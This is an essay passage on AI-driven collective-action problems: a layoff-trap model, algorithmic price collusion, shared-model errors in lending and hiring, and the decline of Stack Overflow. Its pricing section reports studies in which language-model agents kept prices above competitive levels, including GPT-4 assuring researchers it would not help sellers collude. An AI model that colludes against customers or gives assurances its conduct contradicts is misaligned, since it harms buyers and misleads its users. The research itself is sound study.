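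Deterrence can also survive considerable technical progress. Suppose retaliation is so certain and destructive that striking first yields 0 whatever the rival does. Holding back is then never worse, however large *p* becomes. To change this, AI would have to put nearly all of a rival's forces at risk, and the rival could respond with decoys, quieter submarines or more missiles. Jervis thought that a state could protect its ability to retaliate for much less than its rival would spend on trying to destroy it. He was writing about 1970s technology, and nobody knows whether this will remain true. Deterrence is less useful against smaller attacks, since few would believe a threat to use nuclear weapons in response to the hacking of a hospital.

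States have also agreed to limit dangerous technologies. In 1922 Japan accepted a navy three-fifths the size of America's, and the United States promised not to fortify its Pacific islands. Each could then defend its home waters but would have struggled to attack the other's. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union restricted defences against missiles so that both would remain open to retaliation. Jervis observed that such agreements are rare. Japan abandoned naval limits in the 1930s and the United States left the missile treaty in 2002, but both agreements had held for years between serious rivals. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

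### The US–China dialogue

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping went further in late September 2026, when they agreed to hold regular talks on advanced AI. The White House said the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that possible topics included AI agents that escape control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to terrorists and other non-state groups.

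The two countries also agreed to create a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) noted that the announcement did not specify a starting date, which incidents would count or what each side would disclose. By 11 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was saying that the dialogue had begun and the governments were setting up the channel. He also expected them to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). That report, from Russian state media, did not mention any completed session.

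Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a working channel would first require each government to make its own AI companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then need to agree on how serious an incident must be before one warns the other, and probably to assign technical staff to the task.

If Norland's agent breaks into Sudland's power grid by accident, a prompt warning could stop Sudland from treating it as the start of an attack. But a government that had ordered the attack would also want to call it an accident, so a warning is more useful when Sudland can check it. To prove the break-in was an accident, Norland might have to reveal how its systems work, and Triolo thought the warning channel's survival would depend on how well it protected sensitive information.

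The channel would not reduce the advantage of striking first, because neither the United States nor China has agreed to give up any capability. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, said the summit's limited results might already be close to the most that relations between the two countries would allow. In his view, the United States is ahead in AI, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

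## Firms that automate and the demand they share

Rival firms may make each other poorer by laying off workers to cut costs, because those workers are also customers. In February 2026 the payments company Block cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said that AI had made many of the jobs unnecessary and that most companies would reach the same conclusion within a year. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) cites Block as an early example. In the paper's model, firms go ahead with layoffs even when they can all foresee the fall in demand, and both owners and workers lose.

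### One firm's saving and every firm's lost sales

In the model, several identical firms sell the same product. At first people do all the work, and each firm chooses what share of its tasks to automate with AI. Each automated task eliminates one person's job. A task produces one unit of output whether a person or AI does it.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| *N* | Number of firms | 10 |
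| *w* | Wage for a task done by a person | 1 |
| *c* | Cost of the same task done by AI | 0.30 |
| *s* | Saving per automated task, *w* − *c* | 0.70 |
| *α* | Share of its tasks that a firm automates | chosen by the firm |
| *k* | How quickly tasks become harder to hand over; automating a share *α* costs *kα*² ÷ 2 per task | 1 |
| *λ* | Share of their income that workers spend on the sector's product | 0.5 |
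| *η* | Share of lost wages that displaced workers recover, through new jobs or benefits | 0.3 |
| *ℓ* | Spending that the sector loses per automated task, *λ*(1 − *η*)*w* | 0.35 |

Suppose one firm automates one more task and saves 0.70. The person who did the job had a wage of 1 and recovers 0.30 of it, leaving them with 0.70 less to spend. They would have spent half of that on the sector's product, so sales across the sector fall by 0.35. All the firms sell at the same price, which drops until buyers take everything on offer, so a firm that makes a tenth of the output bears a tenth of the loss. The firm that automated therefore loses 0.035 in sales, and the other nine firms together lose 0.315.

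The firm keeps automating until the next task is so hard to hand over that the trouble, *kα*, cancels out its net saving, *s* − *ℓ*/*N*. If the firms decided together, they would subtract the whole of *ℓ* instead of a tenth of it. As long as both answers lie between 0 and 1, this gives:

- each firm deciding alone: *α* = (*s* − *ℓ*/*N*) ÷ *k* = 0.665
- all firms deciding together: *α* = (*s* − *ℓ*) ÷ *k* = 0.35

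When every firm automates the same share *α* of its tasks, each firm gains (*s* − *ℓ*)*α* − *kα*² ÷ 2 per task compared with no automation. That gain is about 0.061 if firms automate 35 per cent of their tasks and 0.012 if they automate 66.5 per cent, so most of the possible gain is lost at the higher share. Workers' total income falls to 76 per cent of its original level at the lower share and to 53 per cent at the higher share.

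Competition makes this worse. A monopolist would automate 35 per cent of its tasks, because it would bear all of the sales lost to its automation. If there were two firms, each would bear only half of the sales lost to its own automation, so each would automate 52.5 per cent of its tasks.

### Why foresight does not help

Every firm in the model knows all of this. The table shows one firm's gain per task, compared with when no firm automates.

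| This firm automates | The other nine automate 35% | The other nine automate 66.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | 0.061 | −0.038 |
| 66.5% | 0.111 | 0.012 |

In both columns, the firm does about 0.05 better by automating more. Its rivals' layoffs reduce its sales whether or not it automates more. Like Ames and Birch in the prisoner's dilemma, the firms need something that changes the payoffs, which a better forecast won't do.

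In this example the firms still end up slightly better off than if AI had never arrived, but this depends on how much of their lost wages displaced workers recover. If workers recovered only 20 per cent, each firm would still have chosen rationally but would finish 0.02 per task worse off than with no automation.

### Policies that leave the incentive alone

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas compare six policies. A basic income pays everyone the same amount, whether or not they have a job. If it raised each firm's sales by 0.1 per task, every number in the table would rise by 0.1, and automating more would still be better by 0.05. Households would be safer, but firms would lay off just as many people. Payments that go only to displaced workers, however, raise *η* and so reduce the lost spending, as does retraining that leads to better jobs.

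A tax on profits fails for a similar reason. If the government takes a fifth of a firm's profit, the choice that is most profitable before tax is also the most profitable after it. Giving workers a share of the profits helps a little, since they spend some of it in the sector. But even if they received nearly all the profits, the firms would still automate about 64 per cent of their tasks.

The firms could also try to agree on restraint. If five of the ten formed a group and maximised their joint profit, each member would automate 52.5 per cent and gain 0.021 per task instead of 0.012. The five outsiders would gain 0.036 without giving anything up, so members would be tempted to leave. An agreement would also be hard to police, because firms can't easily see how much their rivals have automated. It might also be illegal in the European Union, where competition law prohibits firms from agreeing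 to limit technical development.

The policy that works in the model is a Pigouvian tax of *ℓ*(1 − 1/*N*), or 0.315, on each automated task. It charges a firm for the sales the other nine lose because of its layoffs. The tax lowers the saving per automated task from 0.70 to 0.385, and each firm chooses to automate 35 per cent of its tasks.

Whether the firms would welcome the tax depends on how the government uses the revenue. If the government returns it in equal shares, each firm gets the full gain of 0.061. If the government keeps it, each firm ends up 0.049 per task worse off than with no automation, and also worse off than if the firms automated without the tax. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest spending the revenue on retraining to reduce the lost demand, and therefore the tax, over time.

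They conclude that only such a tax can correct the problem. That is true of the six policies they compare, but a subsidy of 0.315 for every task still done by a person would change a firm's choice exactly as the tax does.

### Where the missing money goes

The first welfare theorem can hold even when people affect each other through prices, and the firms in this model hurt each other only through prices. They produce as much as before, and the price falls until everything sells. The goods that displaced workers can no longer afford go to other buyers, who pay less than before. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas count wages and profits but leave out these buyers' gain. They acknowledge a version of this point when they discuss more productive AI, noting that each dollar buys more when prices are lower.

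Compared with the joint optimum, the race costs firms 0.05 per task and workers 0.22, but buyers pay 0.11 less for each unit. Including the buyers' gain reduces the total loss from 0.27 to 0.16, and the main problem now seems to be displaced workers who don't find comparable work. If they all found it, *ℓ* would be zero and firms would automate exactly as much as was best for them jointly.

The value of *λ* deserves more scrutiny than it gets. Setting it at 0.5 assumes that workers spend half their income on the product of the sector that employs them, which few call-centre workers do. If the share were 2 per cent, the ten firms would automate 69.9 per cent of their tasks, only slightly more than the joint optimum of 68.6 per cent, so the trap would hardly matter.

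Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that looking at one sector understates the danger, because layoffs in one sector reduce spending in all the others. This answers the call-centre problem well, but a model of the whole economy also has to account for the money that firms save. Some of it goes to owners, who spend or invest it, and some goes to AI suppliers and data-centre builders, which also have employees.

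In the basic model, owners spend none of their profits in the sector. In an extension, they spend some there, and each firm automates less. If owners spent 90 per cent of their profits on the sector's product, the ten firms would automate about 52 per cent of their tasks, still well above 35 per cent.

Wages may also fall as people lose their jobs, which makes automation less attractive. In one example with seven firms, the wage drops by half a per cent for every percentage point of tasks automated. The firms then automate 44 per cent of tasks, when 26 per cent would be best for them. With a fixed wage, they would automate 65 per cent, when 35 per cent would be best. If wages fell far enough to stop automation, workers would earn little more than the machines cost.

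Two other changes can widen the gap. When AI produces more per task than a person does, each firm also hopes to take sales from its rivals by automating. Because all of them try it, none gains market share, but they lay off more people. New firms entering the market can also widen the gap, because each firm then bears a smaller part of the lost sales.

### A slump or a boom

*Macroeconomic Policies for AI* (Fornaro and Wolf, 2026), a working paper from Universitat Pompeu Fabra, models how money moves through a whole economy. Workers in the model spend everything they earn. Capital owners value wealth for its own sake, so they save a larger share of their income as they get richer. They also invest in new equipment.

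In a numerical example, automation raises the owners' share of national income from 40 to 43 per cent and the economy's productive capacity by 10 per cent. Actual output depends on whether the central bank keeps the real interest rate (the rate after inflation) where it was.

1. At that rate, the total that owners spend and invest settles at the same amount as before.
2. Workers' spending always equals workers' income, so owners' income has to equal what owners themselves spend and invest.
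3. That unchanged amount must now make up 43 per cent of national income instead of 40 per cent.
4. National income therefore falls to 40/43 of its old level, a drop of about 7 per cent.

Workers get a smaller share of a smaller total, and their income falls by about 12 per cent. As in the layoff model, each firm automates to cut its own costs and ignores the sales that other firms lose.

If the central bank instead sets interest rates to keep everyone employed, the same technology produces a boom, and output eventually rises by 10 per cent. Workers lose at first, but their income ends up about 4.5 per cent above where it started. Firms are equally selfish in both cases, so in this model good policy can repair most of the damage without making anyone automate less.

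The central bank may not always manage to keep everyone employed. Automation reduces the demand for labour, so full employment requires lower real wages. Employers rarely cut pay in cash terms, so prices have to rise instead, and the bank has to accept some inflation. Years later it may need an interest rate below zero, which it cannot easily set. Fornaro and Wolf therefore recommend subsidising employment or cutting taxes on labour, which supports workers' incomes and holds down firms' costs. They describe their numbers as highly speculative and say they are not predicting a slump.

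The two papers give the same explanation of why a firm's layoffs can hurt other firms, but they differ on how much of the harm remains after a competent government has responded. The whole-economy model is the better guide to the remaining harm because the layoff model has no central bank or investment.

### Whether new jobs arrive in time

In *The “AI Job Apocalypse” Is a Complete Fantasy* (2026), David George, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, accuses pessimists of the lump-of-labour fallacy, the mistaken belief that there is a fixed amount of work to do. He argues that when machines do more of the work, people think of new things to want. The share of American workers in farming fell from about a third in the early twentieth century to about 2 per cent by 2017, but the workers no longer needed on farms did not stay unemployed. By his count, spreadsheets eliminated about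 a million bookkeeping jobs, while about 1.5 million jobs for financial analysts appeared. He adds that people who get rich from AI will have to spend their money somewhere, which creates work for others.

The firm has a financial interest in the answer. It has invested billions in AI companies, and public fear of job losses could lead to regulation that slows their sales, according to *The AI job apocalypse is ‘unhelpful marketing, bad economics and worse history’* (Lichtenberg, 2026). But the firm's historical examples are real and need a response.

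The layoff model allows for new jobs through *η*, so it does not assume a fixed amount of work. George is in effect predicting that *η* will be high. If displaced workers moved into jobs that paid 20 per cent more, *η* would be 1.2 and *ℓ* would be −0.1. Each automated task would then increase demand in the sector, mostly for other firms. The ten firms would automate 71 per cent of their tasks, although 80 per cent would be best for them as a group, and the right policy would be to subsidise automation.

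George's argument is stronger for the long run than for the years in between. The decline of farm work took most of a century, and a firm that loses customers this year can't wait for an industry that doesn't exist yet. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite 1993 research that found large, lasting earnings losses among displaced workers, which suggests that *η* has usually been below 1.

George's example of travel agents leaves the same question open. Since 2000, employment at American travel agencies has fallen by about half, while average pay there has risen from 87 to 99 per cent of the average for all jobs. He infers that the people who left found work elsewhere, because the overall age-adjusted employment rate has barely changed. He may well be right, but the employment rate does not show what they earned afterwards, and the layoff model depends on earnings.

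Past recoveries also depended on work that machines could not do. The economist Anton Korinek, whom Lichtenberg quotes, thinks that artificial general intelligence would make labour "optional for the economy". George accepts that people can have enough of some things, such as cars, but he finds it absurd to suppose that demand for thinking will run out. Even if he is right, employers may prefer to use machines for the extra thinking. A 2026 paper from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, reduces much of the debate to two questions: when AI will reliably do many work tasks, and how strongly and quickly new jobs will appear.

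### What the 2026 employment figures show

So far there is little sign that AI has caused mass unemployment. Lichtenberg lists several studies cited by George's firm. In a Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta working paper based on four surveys, more than 90 per cent of firms estimated that AI had not affected their employment over the previous three years. A Census Bureau study found modest changes, split almost equally between increases and decreases. In April the Yale Budget Lab described the labour market as largely stable.

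The exception is young people. Researchers at Stanford, led by Erik Brynjolfsson, found a 16 per cent relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. George acknowledges that researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas and the Census Bureau also found, to varying degrees, that entry-level jobs with high exposure to AI were getting harder to find.

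Young people's employment in exposed occupations can decline relative to other occupations without a fall in their total employment, if they take other jobs instead. George also suggests that some of the decline may reflect an ordinary slowdown in hiring, and notes that the same research found growth in entry-level jobs where AI assists workers. Still, employers who want to use AI cautiously might well begin by hiring fewer beginners, because that is easier than dismissing existing staff.

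Even if AI caused the whole decline, that would not show that firms were caught in a trap. In the example, the ten firms automate 35 per cent of their tasks when they decide together, and a monopolist does the same. Many people lose their jobs in both cases, even though no firm is ignoring harm to another. A count of layoffs measures how much firms have automated, but not how much would have been best for them.

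Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest looking for falling profits during layoffs, especially in industries with many competitors, such as customer support. They accept that displacement has not yet been large or fast enough for this test. The results would also be easy to misread, because profits can fall when firms pass their savings on to customers, and in the worked example profits rise slightly even though the firms automate almost twice as much as they should. A researcher would need to show that sales fell because laid-off workers had stopped buying, perhaps by comparing shops in towns that lost many jobs to AI with similar shops in towns that did not.

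## Many firms using similar or interacting algorithms

In the layoff model, prices fell until everything sold. Real firms have to set their prices, and many now leave that to software. They also use software to decide whom to hire, whom to lend to and when to sell shares. Each firm may have good reason to trust its tool, but the market can get worse when the tools respond to each other or make the same mistakes.

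### How prices can stay high without an agreement

Two petrol stations face each other across a road. Each earns 30 a week if both charge a high price and 20 if both charge a low one. If only one cuts its price, it earns 38 that week. Suppose the other station always matches a cut the next week, for one week, and then both return to the high price. A cut then brings in an extra 8 this week and costs 10 next week, so a patient owner leaves the price alone. The owners can escape this prisoner's dilemma without speaking to each other, and drivers pay the higher price as a result.

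Software can learn this by trial and error. A standard method called Q-learning keeps a table of what each possible price is worth in the long run, given the prices that both firms charged last time. After each period, it updates the entry for the price it has just charged:

new estimate = (1 − *a*) × old estimate + *a* × (profit now + *d* × best estimate for next period)

Suppose the learning rate *a* is 0.15 and *d*, the value today of a dollar earned next period, is 0.95. Keeping the high price for ever is worth 30 ÷ (1 − 0.95), or 600. Suppose also that the table's estimate for a price cut is too high, at 620. The software tries the cut and earns 38, but then faces a week of low prices, a position worth 20 + 0.95 × 600 = 590. The new estimate is 0.85 × 620 + 0.15 × (38 + 0.95 × 590), or about 617. If the same thing happens each time, the estimate falls below 600 after 17 trials, and the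 software stops cutting its price.

This example assumes that the rival already punishes price cuts. In a real market both programs would be learning at once, and no theorem guarantees that their strategies would settle. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) therefore uses simulations. The programs started with no information about the market, could not communicate and were not instructed to collude. On a scale where 0 is the competitive profit and 100 is the monopoly profit, two programs typically earned between 70 and 90.

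To find out why, the researchers forced one program to cut its price for a single period. The other responded by cutting its own price, and in most cases prices returned to their old level within five to seven periods. The forced cut lost money in more than 95 per cent of cases. Programs that could not remember past prices, or gave no weight to future profits, charged close to competitive prices. High prices became gradually harder to sustain as the number of firms rose, with the average score falling from 85 with two firms to 64 with three and 56 with four.

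The programs needed about 850,000 periods to settle in a typical setting. That is 19 months if they set a price every minute, or more than 2,000 years if they set one every day.

### Petrol stations in Germany

Assad, Clark and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, looked for the same effect in the prices of every petrol station in Germany, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. No public record showed which stations used it, so the researchers looked for sudden changes in how often a station changed its price, by how much, and how quickly it reacted to rivals. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these changed within eight weeks, and about 30 per cent of stations met this test. Well-run stations might both buy software and earn more, so the researchers used the behaviour of each station's brand to separate the effect of the software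 from the quality of the manager.

Adopters' margins (the pump price minus tax and the wholesale cost) rose by about 9 per cent on average. Stations with no competitor in their postcode area had no significant increase. In areas with two stations, margins did not change if only one station adopted, but rose by 28 per cent if both did. The 28 per cent increase is 2.2 cents a litre, or €1.10 on a 50-litre tank.

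If the software had helped only by predicting demand, the local monopolists should have gained too. Margins in the two-station areas began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted, as one would expect if the programs had to learn. But nobody saw how the software worked, and the size of the effect is uncertain because a different statistical method gave effects about five times as large. In the version that Assad and colleagues published in 2024, margins were also higher only where competing stations all adopted.

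### Language models as price-setters

Large language models do not need a long training period in each new market. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 periods. Each agent saw past prices and its own profits, and wrote notes for its next turn. Its main instruction was to maximise long-run profit. One version of the instructions repeated this goal, while another mentioned that a lower price usually sells more. Both versions led to prices above the competitive level, and the one that repeated the goal brought profits close to a monopolist's.

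The plans in the agents' notes help to explain this. When the researchers replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars, its prices rose by about 5 per cent of the monopoly markup. A sentence about undercutting the rival lowered them by about the same amount.

In February 2026 the researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2. The average price was 1.79, compared with a competitive price of 1.47 and a monopoly price of 1.92, so a much more capable model still priced above the competitive level. GPT-4's responses to the researchers had also included an assurance that it would not lead a seller to collude. Several sellers could therefore check their tools, act in good faith and still overcharge their customers.

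These agents were nearly identical, which real competitors rarely are. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) used the open model DeepSeek-R1 to test agents that differed from one another.

| Sellers in the market | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient agent, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One agent with more data than the other | 7% |
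| One larger model, one smaller | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Most differences between sellers lowered the high prices, as did adding a fourth and fifth seller. A difference in model size did not, because the smaller model followed the larger one's lead. Keppo and colleagues also found that agents respond to an explicit instruction to avoid collusion. Any seller could add that instruction, but a merely rational seller has no reason to give up profit to help its customers.

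### Collusion or poor learning

A program may keep its prices high because it has not learned that a cut would raise its profit, so high prices alone do not prove that programs are punishing each other. According to *Learning to Charge More* (2025), Abada and Lambin attribute the apparent collusion of Q-learning programs to imperfect exploration, meaning too little experimenting with other prices. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) cites work in which such programs did not collude once they explored enough.

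*Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) finds high prices even when firms use simple software that estimates how customers respond to the firm's own price, picks the most profitable price, and never punishes rivals. Suppose a shop loses 10 customers when it alone raises its price by a euro, and gains 5 when its rival does. If the two prices have tended to rise together, the shop's records show a loss of only 5 customers per euro. Software that ignores the rival's price will estimate that customers are half as sensitive to price as they really are, and so charge too much. The rival's software makes the same mistake. The paper shows that prices can come to move together even if the firms experiment independently.

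Customers pay the same under either explanation, but the difference matters to the claim that safe tools and rational use are enough. If the problem is poor learning, the tools are unreliable, and a firm with better software could profit by undercutting the rest. If the problem is punishment, better software would keep prices high.

The experiments show evidence of real punishment. In Calvano and colleagues' main simulations, switching to the best possible response would never have raised a program's long-run profit by more than 1.2 per cent, so its owner had little reason to replace it. The delay in Germany also fits gradual learning better than an immediate blunder. But nobody has shown how much each cause contributes to high prices in real markets.

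### The case against RealPage

Rivals can also be linked through a shared software supplier. RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. In 2024 the US Justice Department sued the company, alleging that the software used confidential data from competing landlords to help them compete less and charge more.

RealPage settled the DOJ's antitrust suit in November 2025 without paying damages or admitting wrongdoing (Rico, 2025, Associated Press). It also accepted a monitor for three years (Reuters, 2025, *Realpage agrees to limit data collecting to settle DOJ rental price fixing*). A federal judge approved the deal in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). The software may no longer use competitors' nonpublic data to recommend rents, and RealPage may not train it on data from active leases (MLex, 2026, *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states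 gets final approval*). The landlord LivCor settled in June, also without any finding or admission of liability (Colorado Attorney General, 2026, *LivCor Consent Judgment*).

The settlement therefore ended the government's case against RealPage without a ruling on whether the software had raised rents. The law firm Taft told landlords in *RealPage, DOJ, and the New "Rules" of Algorithmic Rent Pricing* that they could carry on "mostly with business as usual". The settlement may have more effect than Taft's advice suggests if rent software depends heavily on confidential data. But it would not affect programs like those in the simulations, which need only prices any customer can see. Competition law also mostly targets agreements, which such programs never make.

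### Five lenders and one model

Similar tools can also do harm when they do not respond to each other. Suppose each of five lenders wrongly rejects 10 per cent of sound applicants. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all five reject the same sound applicant is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. If all five use the same model and so make the same mistakes, the chance is one in ten.

Applicants get an average of 0.5 wrongful rejections each whether lenders share a model or make independent mistakes, so a regulator who checked each lender's error rate would see no difference. But almost everyone turned down by one lender can get a loan from another if the mistakes are independent, whereas lenders that share a model all reject the same people.

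This can happen even if the lenders don't share a whole model. Suppose each of the five builds its own, but all the models have a flaw that makes them reject the same 1 per cent of sound applicants, perhaps because the lenders bought data from the same supplier. At least one sound applicant in 100 then can't borrow from any of the five, 1,000 times as many as if the lenders' mistakes were independent.

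### When a more accurate algorithm makes hiring worse

In the lender example, the shared model is no more accurate than the ones it replaces. But Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that a shared algorithm can lower the overall quality of all the firms' decisions even when it is more accurate for each firm on its own.

Suppose three people apply to two firms, and only one applicant, Dana, would be good at the job. The firms choose in random order, and each hires the highest-ranked person still available. A firm's own reviewer ranks Dana first 60 per cent of the time, and an algorithm does so 80 per cent of the time. When either fails to rank Dana first, it puts Eric first because his CV looks impressive, and Dana is equally likely to be second or third. The two firms' reviewers make their rankings independently.

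If both firms use the algorithm, the first to choose hires Dana 80 per cent of the time. When the algorithm doesn't rank her first, the other firm uses the same faulty ranking, which puts her second in half of these cases. One of the firms therefore hires her 90 per cent of the time. If both use their own reviewers, the first firm hires her only 60 per cent of the time. But when it misses her, it takes Eric, and the second firm then uses an independent ranking, which puts Dana above the third candidate 80 per cent of the time (first 60 per cent of the time, and second behind Eric another 20 per cent). One of the firms therefore hires her 60 + 0.8 × 40, or 92, per cent of the time.

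| A firm's chance of hiring Dana | Its rival uses a reviewer | Its rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| It uses a reviewer | 46% | 38% |
| It uses the algorithm | 58% | 45% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does, so both adopt it and end up with a 45 per cent chance instead of 46. This is a prisoner's dilemma, even though the algorithm is clearly more accurate.

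The example works only if the algorithm is better than the reviewers but not too much better. If it ranked Dana first more than 84 per cent of the time, two firms sharing it would do better than two firms each using their own reviewer. If it did so less than about 69 per cent of the time, a firm whose rival used the algorithm would rather keep its reviewer. The firms must also compete for the same people, because if each had its own pool of applicants, the more accurate tool would be better.

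The loss here is small, and losses of this kind may usually be small. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the largest possible welfare loss in a related model of hiring and concludes that sharing an algorithm does not seem to pose a grave risk there. But that result is about total welfare, so we can learn little from it about a person whom every employer turns down.

### Evidence of shared errors

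Firms can avoid sharing a model by buying from different suppliers, but their models may still make many of the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 language models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with about 33 per cent if they had chosen at random among three wrong answers. Models from the same company had more errors in common, but the larger and more accurate models made similar mistakes even when different companies had built them.

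Some of this agreement may have harmless causes. One wrong answer is often more plausible than the others, and if the answer key contains a mistake, the best models will all be marked wrong for giving the correct answer. But Kim and colleagues also found correlated errors when models screened résumés, and the results of their simulated job market broadly matched the theory.

Shared training data seems to be one reason different systems fail the same people. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) found that models trained on the same data were more likely to do so. In 2023 Toups and colleagues studied commercial systems that classify text, images and speech, and found that some users got wrong results from every system available. Improving a single system rarely helped those users.

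*Monocultural Biases* (2026) reports that language models' biases in hiring are correlated, so some groups are more likely than others to be rejected everywhere. These studies establish that current models share errors, but they do not measure how many real applicants have been rejected for every job or loan they sought as a result. Measuring that would require data from many employers or lenders about the same people.

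### Selling at the same moment

In finance, a shared mistake can also get worse as firms react to its effects. Suppose ten funds each use a model that gives a false signal to sell on one day in 20. If the false signals are independent, five or more funds will sell on the same day about once in 60 years. If the funds share a model, all ten sell about once a month. Their sales push down the price, which may trigger sell signals in other models that use prices as an input. A fund that expects these further sales has good reason to sell before they happen.

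Markets have already had broadly similar episodes. In August 2007, several funds that used similar mathematical strategies suffered large losses within a few days. The economists Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo argued that one or more funds had probably sold quickly to raise cash, which lowered the value of what the others held and forced them to sell too. In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and mostly recovered within minutes. US regulators traced it to a large automated sale of futures contracts, which sped up as trading volume rose, regardless of price. Fast-trading programs then passed the contracts back and forth, which raised the volume further.

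Neither episode involved modern AI. The first came from similar strategies and the second from different programs that interacted badly. Regulators' publications about newer models are mainly warnings. The Financial Stability Board, which brings together financial authorities from the largest economies, said in November 2024 that widespread use of the same models and data could make trading, lending and pricing more correlated. The Bank of England warned in April 2025 that AI could lead firms to take similar positions and act alike in a crisis. In October 2025 the Board reported that most authorities were at an early stage of monitoring the use of AI in finance, so a lack of recorded incidents is only weak evidence of safety.

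AI traders might also learn to compete less, as the pricing programs did. Fish and colleagues mention work by Dou, Goldstein and Ji in which Q-learning traders earned more than would be expected under competition, but that was also a simulation.

### When diversity is worth its cost

Sharing a model also has advantages. When lenders use different models, a creditworthy applicant whom one lender wrongly rejects may get a loan from another, but so may an applicant who will default. Suppose each of the five lenders has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly accepting an applicant who will default. If their mistakes are independent, such an applicant who tries all five has a 41 per cent chance of getting at least one loan. With a shared model, the chance stays at 10 per cent.

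Human judgements are also correlated. Kline, Rose and Walters sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to large American employers and reported in 2022 that those with distinctively Black names were about 2 percentage points less likely to get a reply. Replacing many managers with one algorithm could spread a prejudice to every employer, but an auditor could then find the prejudice in that algorithm and remove it for all of them.

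*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) argues that using several algorithms yields better information than using one, provided the single algorithm is only about as good as each of the others. If it is much better, there is a trade-off. A shared model that wrongly rejected 2 per cent of sound applicants instead of 10 per cent would cut average wrongful rejections by four-fifths, but one sound applicant in 50 would still be rejected everywhere. Diversity therefore helps most when people get several chances and need only one success, as with loans and jobs. It helps much less when each person gets a single decision, as with a scan at the local hospital, where a patient wants the most accurate reading.

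The market creates some diversity without intervention, because a sixth lender with a different model could profit from sound applicants whom everyone else rejects. But those applicants are mixed with people the others were right to reject. Suppose there are 10,000 sound applicants and 1,000 unsound ones, and the shared model judges 90 per cent of each group correctly. It accepts 9,000 sound applicants and 100 unsound ones, so about 1 per cent of its borrowers default. That leaves 1,000 sound and 900 unsound applicants. If the sixth lender's model is just as accurate but makes independent mistakes, it accepts 900 of the sound applicants and 90 of the unsound ones, so about 9 per cent of its borrowers default. The sixth lender may still make money, but only by charging higher interest, including to sound borrowers who should have got the cheaper loan.

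When funds with similar models sell shares too cheaply, a fund with a different model can profit by buying them, and its purchases help to stop the fall in prices. It can do this only if it has enough cash to wait for prices to recover, and holding that cash costs it money in every year without a crash. The fund bears the whole cost, while everyone who owns shares benefits from a calmer market, so funds acting in their own interests will probably hold less cash than would be best for the market.

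## Individual use and the knowledge and signals people share

On the website Stack Overflow, anyone could post a question about code and read the answers, so the effort programmers put in there also helped strangers. Someone who asks an AI system instead gets help sooner, but nobody else sees the reply.

### The disappearance of public questions

The German technology site KIberblick's *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026) gives these counts of new questions.

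| Month | New questions |
|---|---|
| March 2014 (the peak) | 207,169 |
| November 2022 (ChatGPT released) | 109,120 |
| December 2024 | 17,915 |
| December 2025 | 4,166 |
| September 2026 | 969 |

The count for a given month varies by query. For example, PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026) gives a count of 3,314 for December 2025.

AI cannot explain the whole decline in Stack Overflow questions, because the number had almost halved before ChatGPT existed. Many users blamed moderators who closed questions as duplicates and were harsh to beginners. To isolate ChatGPT's effect, del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2023), in *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?*, compared Stack Overflow with forums that ChatGPT should have affected less: its Russian and Chinese counterparts, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and mathematics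 forums, because ChatGPT was then poor at mathematics. Weekly posts on Stack Overflow fell by 16 per cent relative to those forums. The comparison would be hard to repeat today, since Chinese programmers now have capable models of their own and AI is no longer poor at mathematics.

Suppose a programmer needs 30 minutes to write a question for a public question-and-answer site and 2 minutes to ask an AI system. Asking the AI saves her 28 minutes, but if 50 people would later have read the public answer and saved 10 minutes each, they lose a total of 500 minutes. She has made no mistake, and better information would not change her choice unless she cared about those strangers. The loss is therefore an externality, even though she has only stopped providing a benefit that others had no right to demand.

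But if the AI system can already give the right answer, the 50 readers can ask it too and lose nothing. The size of the loss depends on how many of the missing questions would have produced answers that AI systems can't give.

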